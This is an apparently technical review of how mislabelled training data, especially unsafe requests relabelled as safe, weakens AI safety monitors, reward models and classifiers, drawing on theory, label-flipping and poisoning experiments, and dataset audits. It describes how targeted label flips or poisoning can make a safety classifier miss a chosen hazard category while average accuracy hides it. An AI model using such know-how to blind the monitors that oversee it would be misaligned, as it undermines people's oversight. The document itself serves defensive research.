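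Angluin and Laird stress that their result concerns only the search for the best-fitting rule. Their own efficient learner tests each part of a rule separately. For a toy monitor with 200 features, it runs 200 tests instead of searching through 2²⁰⁰ possible rules. The rule it finds may not fit the sample best, but its true error is very likely to be small. This works because random noise is unlikely to produce the carefully arranged labels that make the search hard.

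### When a smooth loss picks the wrong rule

The most common smooth loss is the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. If s is the monitor's score, with positive scores meaning "flag", the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)) for an example labelled unsafe and ln(1 + e^s) for one labelled safe. For an example labelled unsafe, a score of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.74, and a score of −5 gives a loss of 5.0. Error minimisation counts each as one error, whereas minimising logistic loss may produce a monitor that makes several small errors to avoid one large one.

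A calculation with a single feature x shows what this can do under one-class flipping. Suppose that 200 safe requests have x = 0, 100 mildly worded unsafe requests have x = 1, and 100 blatant ones have x = 10. A random share ρ of each unsafe kind is relabelled as safe. A linear probe with one weight and an offset, trained to the lowest possible logistic loss, then assigns these probabilities of being unsafe:

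| Kind of request | x | Number | Probability learned at ρ = 10% | Probability learned at ρ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 200 | 25% | 20% |
| Unsafe, mild | 1 | 100 | 34% | 25% |
| Unsafe, blatant | 10 | 100 | 96% | 75% |

With a threshold of one half, the probe passes every mild request, so its false-negative rate is 50%. Error minimisation would have put the cut-off between 0 and 1 and made no mistakes. On clean labels the probe would have done the same.

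The blatant requests labelled safe cause the failure. A steep slope would give them very high scores and therefore very large losses, so the slope stays shallow. With a shallow slope, the mild requests get almost the same score as the safe ones, which outnumber them two to one. In this example, the probe starts to miss the mild requests at a ρ of about 5%, far below the 50% limit for error minimisation. A lower threshold would still separate the mild requests from the safe ones here, but a developer would have to know it was needed.

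Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that such failures can occur at any rate of uniform noise below one half. Their theorem covers linear rules and a broad class of convex losses (bowl-shaped functions, which are easy to minimise), including the logistic loss. For each noise rate and loss, there is a dataset that some linear rule classifies perfectly, but on which the rule with the lowest loss gets half the examples wrong. Stopping training early does not prevent this, and limiting the total size of the weights helps little.

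Their dataset has two features and four examples, all from the same class. For a monitor, all four would be unsafe, so uniform noise is the same as flipping only unsafe labels. One example is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), for a small positive γ. A monitor that flags every example with a positive first feature classifies all four correctly. However, mislabelled copies of the example at (1, 0) keep the weight on the first feature small, and the example at (γ, 5γ) raises the weight on the second feature until the two examples at (γ, −γ) are classified as safe.

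With logistic loss, γ = 0.05 and 20% of labels flipped, the learned weights are about 1.64 and 2.60. Both examples in the pair then score about −0.05, so the monitor passes them. This rule disagrees with 50% of all the training labels after flipping, while the correct rule disagrees with 20%. Long and Servedio's rules have no offset. A probe with an offset could fit the data as well as possible by giving all four examples the same positive score. But an offset doesn't always prevent the failure, since the probe in the one-feature example has one and still fails.

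### The family of rules matters too

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that linear rules cause this failure, rather than convex losses. They built a boosting algorithm, which combines many simple rules into one, and showed that it can fail on Long and Servedio's data if the combined rule must be linear. If it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers instead, it learns the best possible rule at any noise rate below one half.

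The one-feature example shows why. At ρ = 10%, the shares labelled unsafe are 0%, 90% and 90%. A linear probe must raise its score by the same amount for every unit of x, so it cannot fit all three, whereas a decision tree can do so with one split at x = 0.5. Long and Servedio made a similar point, that a learner with no limit on its rules can give all its answers with equally low confidence, so that no single error adds an especially large loss.

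van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, state the general result for uniform noise. If the family of rules has no restrictions, it is enough for the loss to be classification-calibrated, meaning that the scores with the lowest expected loss always give the best decisions. The logistic loss qualifies. The price is that richer families need more data.

Under one-class flipping, an unrestricted model family trained on logistic loss would learn (1 − ρ)p(x), so the developer would still need to lower the threshold. A fine-tuned language model comes much closer to being unrestricted than a linear probe does. Whether a probe is flexible enough depends on how the protected model's activations represent harmful requests, and a developer can't assume that a linear boundary will fit them.

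### Symmetric losses

Another option is to change the loss. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two labels add up to a constant, whatever the score. Counting errors gives a symmetric loss because every decision is wrong for exactly one of the two labels. The logistic loss is not symmetric, because its two values add up to 1.39 at a score of 0 and 5.01 at a score of 5.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, showed that under uniform noise a symmetric loss behaves as the error count does:

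average loss on noisy labels = (1 − 2η) × average loss on clean labels + ηK.

If the loss is symmetric and every label is flipped at the same rate η, the rule with the lowest loss is the same for noisy and clean labels, in any family of rules, and the developer doesn't need to know η. The sigmoid loss, a smoothed version of the error count, is symmetric, but the standard convex losses are not. If flip rates vary by input, the learned rule's loss on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2η_max) times the lowest achievable, where η_max is the highest flip rate. When η_max is 40%, this bound is five times the lowest achievable loss.

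When a fraction ρ of unsafe examples is relabelled as safe, training with a symmetric loss still counts misses only 1 − 2ρ times as much as false positives, as error minimisation does. A developer who knows ρ can correct this by multiplying the loss on every example labelled safe by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which follows from a theorem of Ghosh and colleagues. The factor is 0.54 at ρ = 30% and 0.25 at ρ = 60%.

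A developer who doesn't know ρ can average the loss separately over the examples labelled unsafe and those labelled safe, then weight the two averages equally. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) that random flips don't change which rule minimises this balanced loss if the loss is symmetric. Menon and colleagues had already shown this for balanced error, which is hard to minimise directly. With any other loss, the flips add a term equal to β/2 times the average, over unsafe cases, of the sum of the losses under the two labels, where β is the share of safe-labelled examples that are actually unsafe. For the logistic loss, this term is smallest at a score of zero, so it pushes the scores of unsafe cases towards zero.

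Symmetric losses have drawbacks for monitors. A symmetric loss that never goes below zero cannot be convex, so training may get stuck at a poor solution. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also show that the scores with the lowest loss indicate only which class is more likely, not how likely it is. A developer could not use such scores to flag everything with at least a 10% probability of harm.

If the loss may go below zero, the one convex choice is what van Rooyen and colleagues call the unhinged loss, which falls linearly as a score moves towards its label. For a linear probe with balanced classes, the solution is the average activation of the unsafe examples minus that of the safe examples. Random one-class flips multiply the length of this difference by 1 − β but leave its direction the same at any ρ below 100%, so a probe built from the two averages needs only the right threshold.

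A linear probe trained with the unhinged loss can be robust to flipped labels and still classify badly. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives an example in which half of the data lies close to the boundary and two other examples lie far from it. The far examples dominate the average, so the unhinged loss produces a linear rule that misclassifies half of the data, even though the labels are clean and another linear rule fits them perfectly. Long and Servedio note that the method has been reasonably accurate on natural data. Van Rooyen and colleagues also proved that a strong penalty on large weights pushes many ordinary losses towards the unhinged solution, so a heavily regularised logistic probe has some of the same strengths and weaknesses.

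### Correcting the loss for one-class flips

Natarajan and colleagues found a way to change a loss so that its average over noisy labels equals the original loss on clean labels. Van Rooyen and colleagues give the formula for uniform noise. For one-class flipping, let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the original losses for an unsafe and a safe label. The corrected losses are

unsafe label: (ℓ₊ − ρℓ₋) / (1 − ρ)
safe label: ℓ₋.

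A truly unsafe example keeps its label with probability 1 − ρ and is relabelled "safe" with probability ρ, so its expected loss is (ℓ₊ − ρℓ₋) + ρℓ₋ = ℓ₊. A safe example always has the label "safe" and a loss of ℓ₋.

For the logistic loss, ℓ₋ = ℓ₊ + s, and the corrected loss for an unsafe label simplifies to

ℓ₊ − ρs / (1 − ρ).

The correction thus rewards high scores on examples labelled unsafe. Suppose 100 unsafe requests have the same score s, and 30 of them are mislabelled as safe. Each of the other 70 has a corrected loss of ℓ₊ − (3/7)s, for a total of 70ℓ₊ − 30s. The 30 mislabelled requests add 30ℓ₊ + 30s, which brings the total to 100ℓ₊, the same as with clean labels. In the one-feature example, the corrected loss would therefore lead the probe to flag both kinds of unsafe request.

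*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why this is convenient for linear probes. The bonus is proportional to the score, so the corrected logistic loss is still convex. The paper also shows that, with this kind of loss, the labels affect a linear rule only through the average of the inputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label. A developer can correct that average instead of the loss. Under one-class flipping, each example labelled unsafe gets a weight of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 1.86 at ρ = 30%, and each example labelled safe gets −1.

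Without any correction for label noise, Patrini and colleagues can guarantee only approximate robustness. Their bound grows with the flip rate and with the length of that average vector, so it depends on the data. This is consistent with Long and Servedio's result, because the average vector in their dataset is well away from zero.

The correction requires random flips, a constant ρ and a good estimate of ρ. The data determine ρ only under restrictive conditions. If the estimate is too low, the correction removes only part of the damage. If every unsafe example on a topic has been relabelled as safe, no examples on that topic receive the bonus, so the correction has no effect there.

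Flexible models create another problem because the bonus has no upper limit. In the calculation with 100 requests, the 30 mislabelled requests cancel the bonus only because they have the same score as the other 70. A large network may be able to score each request separately. It could then raise the scores of the 70 without limit while keeping those of the 30 low, and the total loss would keep falling. The corrected loss therefore requires a model that does not memorise its training labels, or training that stops before the model memorises them.

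### Memorising wrong labels

A network with many more weights than training examples can often fit every label, including the wrong ones. Its predictions on the training set then match the wrong labels, so comparing predictions with labels does not reveal the errors. A linear probe on 5,000 activations can typically fit every label in a set of about 5,000 examples, but not in a set of a million.

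Networks usually learn the wrong labels late. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by Liu and colleagues that networks learn the clean patterns first. In 2022, Tänzer and colleagues described three phases in the training of the language model BERT: it fits the main pattern, settles, and then memorises the noisy examples. Early stopping tries to end training before the last phase. A related method discards examples whose loss is still high early in training, on the theory that their labels are probably wrong.

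Discarding high-loss examples and stopping training early both carry risks for a monitor. Unusual kinds of unsafe request can also have a high loss early on, and discarding them would remove the examples the monitor most needs. If a labelling tool has marked an entire topic as safe, the error is a simple pattern that the network may learn early. And a developer who decides when to stop by checking accuracy on data with the same flipped labels will favour a monitor that has learned those flips.

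A model can memorise all its training labels, including wrong ones, and still classify new examples well. Theorists call this benign overfitting and have proved that it happens for linear models and small networks on idealised data with very many dimensions.

A simple linear model shows the mechanism. Suppose each request's activations have one part that it shares with all other requests on its topic and one part that is unique to it. Topics do not overlap. Many probes fit all the labels exactly, and gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, finds the one with the smallest weights. For a new request on a topic with n training examples, that probe's score is

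m × (number labelled unsafe − number labelled safe) / (R + nm),

where m and R are the squared lengths of the shared and unique parts. Take the topic with 60 unsafe examples again. If 18 of them are relabelled as safe, the probe reproduces all 18 wrong labels through their unique parts. The difference is still 42 − 18 = 24, so it flags new requests on the topic. With 31 flips the difference is 29 − 31 = −2, and the probe passes them.

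Even with benign overfitting, a model therefore follows the majority label on each topic, as it does under error minimisation, and has no protection against an adversary who concentrates the flips on one topic. Benign overfitting also requires that the details a model uses to memorise an example appear nowhere else. Ten paraphrases of a mislabelled request share much of their content, so the model can also mislabel new requests with similar content.

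### What is known about fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuned models can fall well short of the accuracy the theorems guarantee, even at noise rates the theorems cover. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trained three language models to tell positive reviews from negative ones after flipping labels in both directions. The Angluin–Laird guarantee covers a noise rate of 40%, but at that rate the accuracy of one model, Qwen2, fell from 94% to 58%. The noise was close to the kind Angluin–Laird assumes, so the likely causes are the training method and the number of examples.

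Restricting how much of the model can change may limit memorisation. The same paper cites Kim and colleagues, who found in 2024 that training small add-on modules is generally more robust to wrong labels than training all the weights. But Qwen2, which was trained with such modules, did worse at 40% noise than the older GPT-2, which had all its weights trained. The paper also found that the noise mainly affected the layers most specialised for the task. A probe on a frozen model avoids this damage because its labels cannot change the activations it reads.

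Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied a setting closer to a monitor's. They fine-tuned a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, using examples and labels from a language model, and compared uniform flips with flips that always replaced an answer with the one most easily confused with it. At a rate of 20%, the confusable flips reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the uniform flips, in one run of each. The confusable flips made the wrong labels consistent with one another, as one-class flipping also does. Both noise rates were below one half, so the condition on the rate does not explain the difference.

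Khan and Misri also found that the classifier was underconfident in every noisy run, with average confidence below accuracy, whereas the model trained on clean labels was overconfident. The underconfidence may come partly from their calibration step, which used some of the corrupted labels. If label noise lowers a monitor's scores in the same way, a threshold chosen for an earlier monitor trained on clean labels will miss more unsafe cases.

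These experiments still leave out much of what a monitor faces. Khan and Misri's test questions came from the same generator as the training data, and neither study had an adversary choose which labels to flip or rewrite the inputs. Errors in real data may also do more damage than random ones. Zhu and colleagues (2022), also cited in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that BERT was robust to artificial label noise but much less so to realistic errors that depended on the input.

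The table compares the theorems' assumptions with the two common kinds of monitor. The assumptions in the last four rows depend mainly on the data, so the answers are the same for both kinds.

| Assumption | Linear probe | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds the rule with the fewest disagreements | Unmet: a smooth loss can favour another rule | Unmet, for the same reason |
| Training finds the lowest value of its own loss | Met for logistic loss, if training runs long enough | Unknown |
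| The family can represent the probabilities of the flipped labels | Unknown: depends on the activations | Unknown, but more likely than for a probe |
| The model cannot memorise individual labels | Met if examples far outnumber activations | Unmet, unless training stops early enough |
| Some available rule makes no errors on clean data | Unmet if the same text can be safe or unsafe, otherwise unknown | Unmet if the same text can be safe or unsafe, otherwise unknown |
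| Flips are random, with one rate for all unsafe examples | Unknown for accidental errors, unmet for an adversary | Unknown for accidental errors, unmet for an adversary |
| The developer knows ρ (for corrected losses) | Unmet without a clean audit set or similar evidence | Unmet without a clean audit set or similar evidence |
| Examples are independent | Unmet for paraphrased and translated copies | Unmet for paraphrased and translated copies |
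| Requests in use resemble the training data | Unmet when people search for requests that get through | Unmet when people search for requests that get through |

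## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Experiments can show how much the gaps between theory and practice matter. Researchers take a dataset whose labels they trust, flip a known share of them, train a classifier and test it against unflipped labels. According to the theorems, random flips should do little harm as long as they affect a small share of each class. Flips confined to one class should make a classifier with a threshold of one half collapse once they affect about half of that class. Deliberately chosen flips should do far more damage than the same number of random ones, mostly on the inputs they target.

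The results largely agree with the theorems about random and selected flips. Nearly all the experiments flip labels in both directions, so they hardly test the collapse. Few researchers report false-negative and false-positive rates, so most of the evidence is accuracies and other averages.

### Early experiments

The first studies used support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. Biggio and colleagues compared random and selected flips in 2011. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), selected flips did damage even when the training method was meant to be robust. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) extended that study and another from 2012. Its attacker knows the classifier and all the training data, can flip labels of either class, and aims to maximize overall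 error.

On a synthetic problem with a curved boundary and 200 training examples, 20 selected flips raised a support vector machine's error from 2.5% to 21.75%. This is close to the theoretical worst case for a learner that minimises the number of training errors. Apart from sampling error, an adversary who flips 10% of the labels can raise such a learner's error to at most 20 percentage points above that of the best rule. If the best rule has an error of 2.5%, the limit is 22.5%. Support vector machines minimise a convex loss instead of the error count, so the limit does not strictly apply to them.

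Xiao and colleagues also used five real datasets, with 500 training examples from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the flips they selected raised the error to nearly 50%, while random flips raised it to barely 30%. Flipping the examples farthest from the boundary worked well against linear classifiers but not against those with curved boundaries. The one-feature example in the previous section shows the same pattern. Labelling blatant requests as safe makes a linear probe miss the mild ones, but a decision tree still catches the mild ones.

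In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski and colleagues studied error on particular groups of inputs rather than overall error. Their adversary adds mislabelled examples of one group instead of relabelling existing ones, and the number it may add is a share of that group's size, not of the whole dataset. In a group of 2,000 examples, relabelling 1,000 produces a tie between right and wrong labels, whereas an adversary who can only add examples needs 2,000. *Fragile Giants* (2024), which studies such attacks on larger models, defines the attacker's aim as low accuracy on the group with no effect on other inputs, so average accuracy over all inputs would tend to hide a successful attack.

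### Random flips in text classifiers

The experiment closest to a monitor's situation is in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026). Na trained LeanGuard, a safety classifier with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 examples to judge whether a request is harmful, whether an answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Na flipped up to 30% of the training labels uniformly at random, then did the same with a smaller model, T5.

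The tests are scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful cases that are flagged). LeanGuard's F1 fell from 83.0 with clean labels to 80.6 with 30% of labels flipped. Different changes in a monitor's behaviour could produce that drop. If precision and recall both started at 83% and only recall fell, the false-negative rate would have risen from 17% to about 22%. If only precision fell, the classifier would have raised more false alarms but missed no more harmful cases.

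Khan and Misri flipped labels in a task with 2,818 training examples, where a classifier picks one of several options, such as the right department for a support ticket. The table also includes the three review classifiers from *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. The first two rows show F1 and the others show accuracy, all in percent.

| Classifier | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
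|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, safety | 83.0 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.6 | – |
| T5, safety | 80.0 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 75.4 | – |
| ModernBERT-large, choice of options | 86.9 | 86.7 | 83.5 | – | 78.2 |
| GPT-2, reviews | 91.3 | – | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2, reviews | 94.4 | – | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2, reviews | 94.1 | – | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered scores by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and flipping 40% lowered them by 9 to 37 points. Small differences in the table mean little. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with clean ones, probably by chance, and Khan and Misri's classifier lost 0.2 points at 10%, which is well within chance variation.

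Theory also predicts roughly how much data random flips waste. In the Angluin–Laird bound, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², so at η = 20% a noisy dataset is worth about 36% as many clean examples. Na's results are in the same range. LeanGuard scored 81.4 when trained on a quarter of the data with clean labels, almost the same as with all the data and 20% of the labels flipped. For Khan and Misri's classifier, flipping 20% cost about as much as losing 60% of the data. (The formula is for two classes, so it fits their task only loosely.)

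Na trained LeanGuard for only one pass through the data, and credits this early stopping with some of its robustness. Longer training can remove that protection. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), an image classifier trained for 40 passes reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels in a tracked sample. A monitor trained for many passes may therefore be less robust than LeanGuard.

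For a monitor, the biggest gap in Na's experiment is that it didn't measure how flipped labels affect detection at a strict false-positive rate. Even with clean labels, LeanGuard caught only 44.8% of harmful cases when the threshold was set to flag 1% of safe ones. Na didn't repeat this measurement after flipping labels.

### Ranking and thresholds

Wrong labels can make a monitor worse at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones, or shift its scores so that the old threshold no longer works. Resetting the threshold fixes only the shift. Accuracy and F1 measured at a single threshold combine the two effects, but experiments on reward models can separate them.

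A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use it to train the chatbot or to select its answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one, and flipping a label means marking the other answer as better. Relabelling unsafe examples as safe changes labels in one direction, and these flips have no comparable direction. Reward models are useful for this question because researchers can separately measure whether the model scores the better answer higher and how far apart the two scores are.

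Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of answers and tested them on 8,552 others. Swapping the labels on a random 10% of the training pairs lowered test accuracy by only 0.9 points. With 30% swapped, the smaller of two models still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly, and at 50% it was down to chance. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank much sooner, halving at 16% swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

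Theory predicts that score gaps shrink when a model learns the flipped probabilities. Random swaps at rate η multiply small gaps by 1 − 2η, so a 25% swap rate halves them, and a lower swap rate is enough to halve large gaps. The smaller model's gaps therefore shrank about as much as expected, while the larger model's shrank less than this calculation suggests.

A similar change could disable a monitor that uses a high threshold. If 20% of all labels are flipped at random, a monitor that learns the resulting probabilities gives no case a score above 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, it flags nothing, even if its ranking is perfect. One-class flipping at ρ = 20% puts the same upper limit on scores. The developer could fix this by setting a new threshold on a clean audit set.

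Ranking also suffers. In Wu's experiment, randomly swapping 10% of the training pairs reversed the model's preference on 11% of test pairs, and swapping 30% reversed it on 20%. Part of this may be ordinary variation between training runs, since Khan and Misri found that retraining on clean labels with a different random seed changed 9.5% of decisions, but the 20% is harder to explain that way.

Label noise may do more damage to rare classes. *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (2024) reports an experiment on 148,000 Wikipedia comments, about 3% of them toxic, with between 1% and 20% of the labels corrupted. As the corrupted share rose, the area under the precision-recall curve kept falling for standard training. This measure covers all thresholds, so a shifted threshold cannot explain the drop. If the flips were uniform, then at the 20% level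 about eight non-toxic comments were labelled toxic for every toxic comment labelled correctly.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows that doubling the number of safe examples in a balanced training set made a safety classifier pass some borderline cases it had previously flagged. The experiment flipped no labels, but flipping unsafe labels to safe should have a similar effect on borderline cases. Doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds that the classifier assigns to "unsafe", so with a threshold of one half, it flags an input only if p(x) was above two-thirds in the balanced set. One-class flipping at ρ = 25% raises the cut-off to the same level.

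Wu also tested using a damaged reward model to choose answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the reward model picked the best, and a reward model trained on clean labels graded the picks. After random swaps of half the training pairs, the picks were no better than random choices. Yet the damaged model still gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. Rising scores are not evidence that a reward model works, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, even if the scores are random.

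### Where the collapse at one half appears

Several reward models fell to chance when about half their labels were wrong. In *PaTaRM* (2025), randomly flipping 50% of the preferences reduced a standard reward model to chance, while a second design kept some ability to rank answers. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information, so that ability must have come from earlier training.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows how late the fall can come. Its experiments replaced a share of the labels with random ones, which should still point the right way about half the time:

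| Labels replaced at random | Labels pointing the wrong way (approximate) | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% |

A larger dataset can offset some of this damage. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), about a third of 300,000 preference labels were wrong, and performance still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely. According to the theory behind that trend, it takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy.

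These experiments don't test the collapse that theory predicts for monitors. Flipping half of all labels at random leaves nothing to learn, but flipping half of the labels in one class (ρ = 50%) leaves enough information for the monitor to work at a lower threshold. Testing this would require flipping labels in only one class and trying several thresholds.

### Selected flips

Label flips do more damage when they are consistent. When Khan and Misri flipped 20% of the labels, always replacing a given class with the same easily confused one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, about as much as if they had trained on 564 clean examples instead of 2,818.

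They didn't try partners chosen at random, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of consistent errors from that of plausible ones. They also worked out the partners from the test questions, which may exaggerate the harm. But real mistakes may well look like this, because when a second language model disagreed with the original labels on questions of this type, it chose the partner about half the time.

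In Wu's experiment the damage depended on which pairs were swapped. The figures are for the smaller model:

| Training pairs swapped | Test pairs on which the preference reversed |
|---|---|
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Swapping the closest 30% therefore did almost as much damage as making all the labels uninformative. Careless annotators could make similar swaps by accident, because they are most likely to mislabel close pairs. In a separate test, Wu told language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. The models were more likely to go along with this when their original preference was weak.

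Selection also mattered in other experiments on language models. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tuned models directly on preference labels about harmlessness. Flipping a selected 25% of the labels had the same effect as flipping 50% at random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the example, and two standard tuning methods quickly lost accuracy as the share of flips rose. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained the language model RoBERTa to classify film reviews, and it became less accurate as they flipped more of the most influential labels.

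These results confirm that the same number of flips can do very different amounts of harm. Most of them are averages over all test cases, so they provide less information about which cases are affected. An adversary who hides one hazard category, as in the earlier example with 2,000 requests, would barely change such an average.

Each experiment also tests only particular ways of choosing which labels to flip, so the damage it measures is a lower bound on the worst case. Xiao and colleagues note that finding the most damaging set of flips is NP-hard even for support vector machines, and they used approximations. Although a large effect proves that a classifier is vulnerable, a small one may only mean that nobody tried a more damaging set of flips.

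In *Rapid Poison*, corrupting about 1% of a safety classifier's training data made it miss chosen inputs. The corruption changed the text as well as the labels, so theorems that cover only label noise don't apply to this result.

### Flipping one class only

The clearest experiment with flips in one direction is in *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which describes a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. About 3% of the classifier's training examples were trucks, and the experimenters relabelled some of those as cars.

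| Trucks relabelled as cars | Share of all labels | Estimated share of truck labels (ρ) | Trucks classified as cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | about 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 17% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 1% | 33% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | 2% | 67% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

The estimates of ρ assume that exactly 3% of about 9,600 training examples were trucks. If they are right, the classifier failed at a ρ far below the 50% limit for random flips. Its false-negative rate also exceeded the worst case for selected flips, which is about 33% at a ρ of 17%. That bound assumes that training minimises error and that a perfect rule is available, but a classifier with 87.6% accuracy probably had no such rule.

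The experiment shows that overall accuracy can stay the same while one rare class fails, which is the main danger for a monitor, but it is weak evidence about the value of ρ at which this starts. If the classifier had recognised nearly all trucks before the flips, losing them should have reduced overall accuracy by almost three points, but 48 flips didn't reduce it at all. The paper's explanation is that accuracy varies by more than this between training runs. The classifier may instead have already been poor at recognising trucks, mistaking them for something other than cars. Four times as many flips also made no difference, which is odd.

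No published study appears to have tested the effect of one-class flips alone on a safety classifier. A researcher could adapt Na's set-up to do this fairly easily, by flipping the same number of labels in three ways: at random in both classes, at random among the unsafe examples, and within a single hazard category. Repeating this with ρ at 20%, 40% and 60% would cover both sides of the predicted collapse.

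For each version, the researcher would measure false negatives and false positives on a clean audit set, first at the original threshold and then after resetting it to flag 1% of safe examples. If the theory holds, random flips among the unsafe examples should cause many more false negatives at the original threshold, and resetting the threshold should correct most of them. Resetting should help much less when most of one category is relabelled, because the monitor would have learned to score that category like safe examples. The researcher would have to report the false-negative rate for that category separately, since the overall rate could hide it.

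## Label errors measured in safety datasets

In the experiments above, researchers chose which labels to flip. When nobody has attacked a safety dataset, its errors usually run in both directions, so they resemble one-class flipping less than an attacker's errors would. But they also depend on content, and different labellers often make the same ones. Both properties violate the assumptions of the Angluin–Laird model. A labeller who consistently misses one kind of unsafe example can do as much damage as an adversary.

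To measure ρ, an auditor has to relabel a sample and count the errors among the unsafe examples. Many publications give only overall agreement, often as Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 if two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If both call half the examples unsafe, a κ of 0.6 means that they agree on 80%. Kappa does not measure the direction of the disagreements.

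### An early estimate by algorithm

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched for label errors in 11 datasets of online comments and chatbot conversations. Their algorithm represents each text as a list of numbers, finds the texts closest to it, and assumes that these neighbours share its true label. It estimates a flip rate for each class from the pattern of disagreements between neighbours' labels, then corrects the labels that fit their neighbours worst. It changed 6.16% of labels on average, ranging from about 2% to 15% across the datasets, but people checked only some of the changes.

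Many errors in the worst dataset came from how Zhu and colleagues prepared it. Anthropic had published pairs of conversations and marked the less harmful one in each. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs, labelling the marked conversation harmless and the other harmful, so if both were harmful, one got the wrong label. They also cut long conversations from another Anthropic dataset into single exchanges and gave each the whole conversation's label, so an exchange in which a user asks for help with an unspecified plan was labelled harmful.

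The algorithm assumes that label flips don't depend on an example's content. If a labeller marked a whole topic as safe, each example's neighbours would have the same wrong label, and the algorithm would find nothing to correct.

Its estimates for the two directions of error are also questionable. It estimated that 30% of the harmless comments in Civil Comments, a collection of about two million reader comments, were labelled toxic. At least 30% of all comments would then be labelled toxic, but Zhu and colleagues put the ratio of harmless to harmful labels in this dataset at about ten to one, which means only about 9% are labelled harmful.

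### Errors in each direction

Later audits compare two sets of labels directly. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had six students relabel only borderline prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers, without seeing the original labels (*Paved with True Intents*, 2026). A prompt was borderline if three classifiers together gave it a 35% to 65% probability of harm. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares labels from Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with the human labels on 1.25 million Civil Comments posts. Five members of the *ATBench* (2026) author team checked all 1,000 of its synthetic records of AI agents at work.

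The table includes the algorithm's estimate for BeaverTails, a set of more than 300,000 chatbot exchanges.

| Labels under test | Compared with | Unsafe labelled safe | Safe labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, original | Zhu and colleagues' algorithm | 11.1% of unsafe | 15.4% of safe |
| WildGuardMix, borderline prompts | Six students | 15.2% of all prompts | 12.3% of all prompts |
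| Civil Comments, by Haiku | Human labels | 34.9% of toxic | 18.8% of non-toxic |
| ATBench, before the check | Five reviewers | 0.2% of unsafe | 0.8% of safe |

The WildGuardMix figures are shares of all prompts, so they don't give ρ directly. If half the prompts on which the students and the original labels agreed were harmful, ρ would be about 30%, and about 25% of safe prompts would be labelled unsafe.

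However, the students often disagreed with one another, with a κ of 0.55. With balanced classes, that corresponds to disagreement on about 22% of prompts, not much below the 27.5% on which they departed from the original labels. Much of the 27.5% may therefore come from prompts that are hard to judge. There is some evidence that the students' labels were better. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a classifier on them instead of the original labels for the same prompts, its average F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811.

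Haiku's errors are the clearest example of unequal rates. Its figures imply that about 7.6% of the comments were toxic, so out of 10,000 comments it would mislabel about 260 of 760 toxic ones and about 1,740 of 9,240 harmless ones. A toxic comment was almost twice as likely to get the wrong label, but most of the wrong labels were on harmless comments because there were far more of them. Nearly four in five of Haiku's "toxic" labels were wrong when judged against the human labels.

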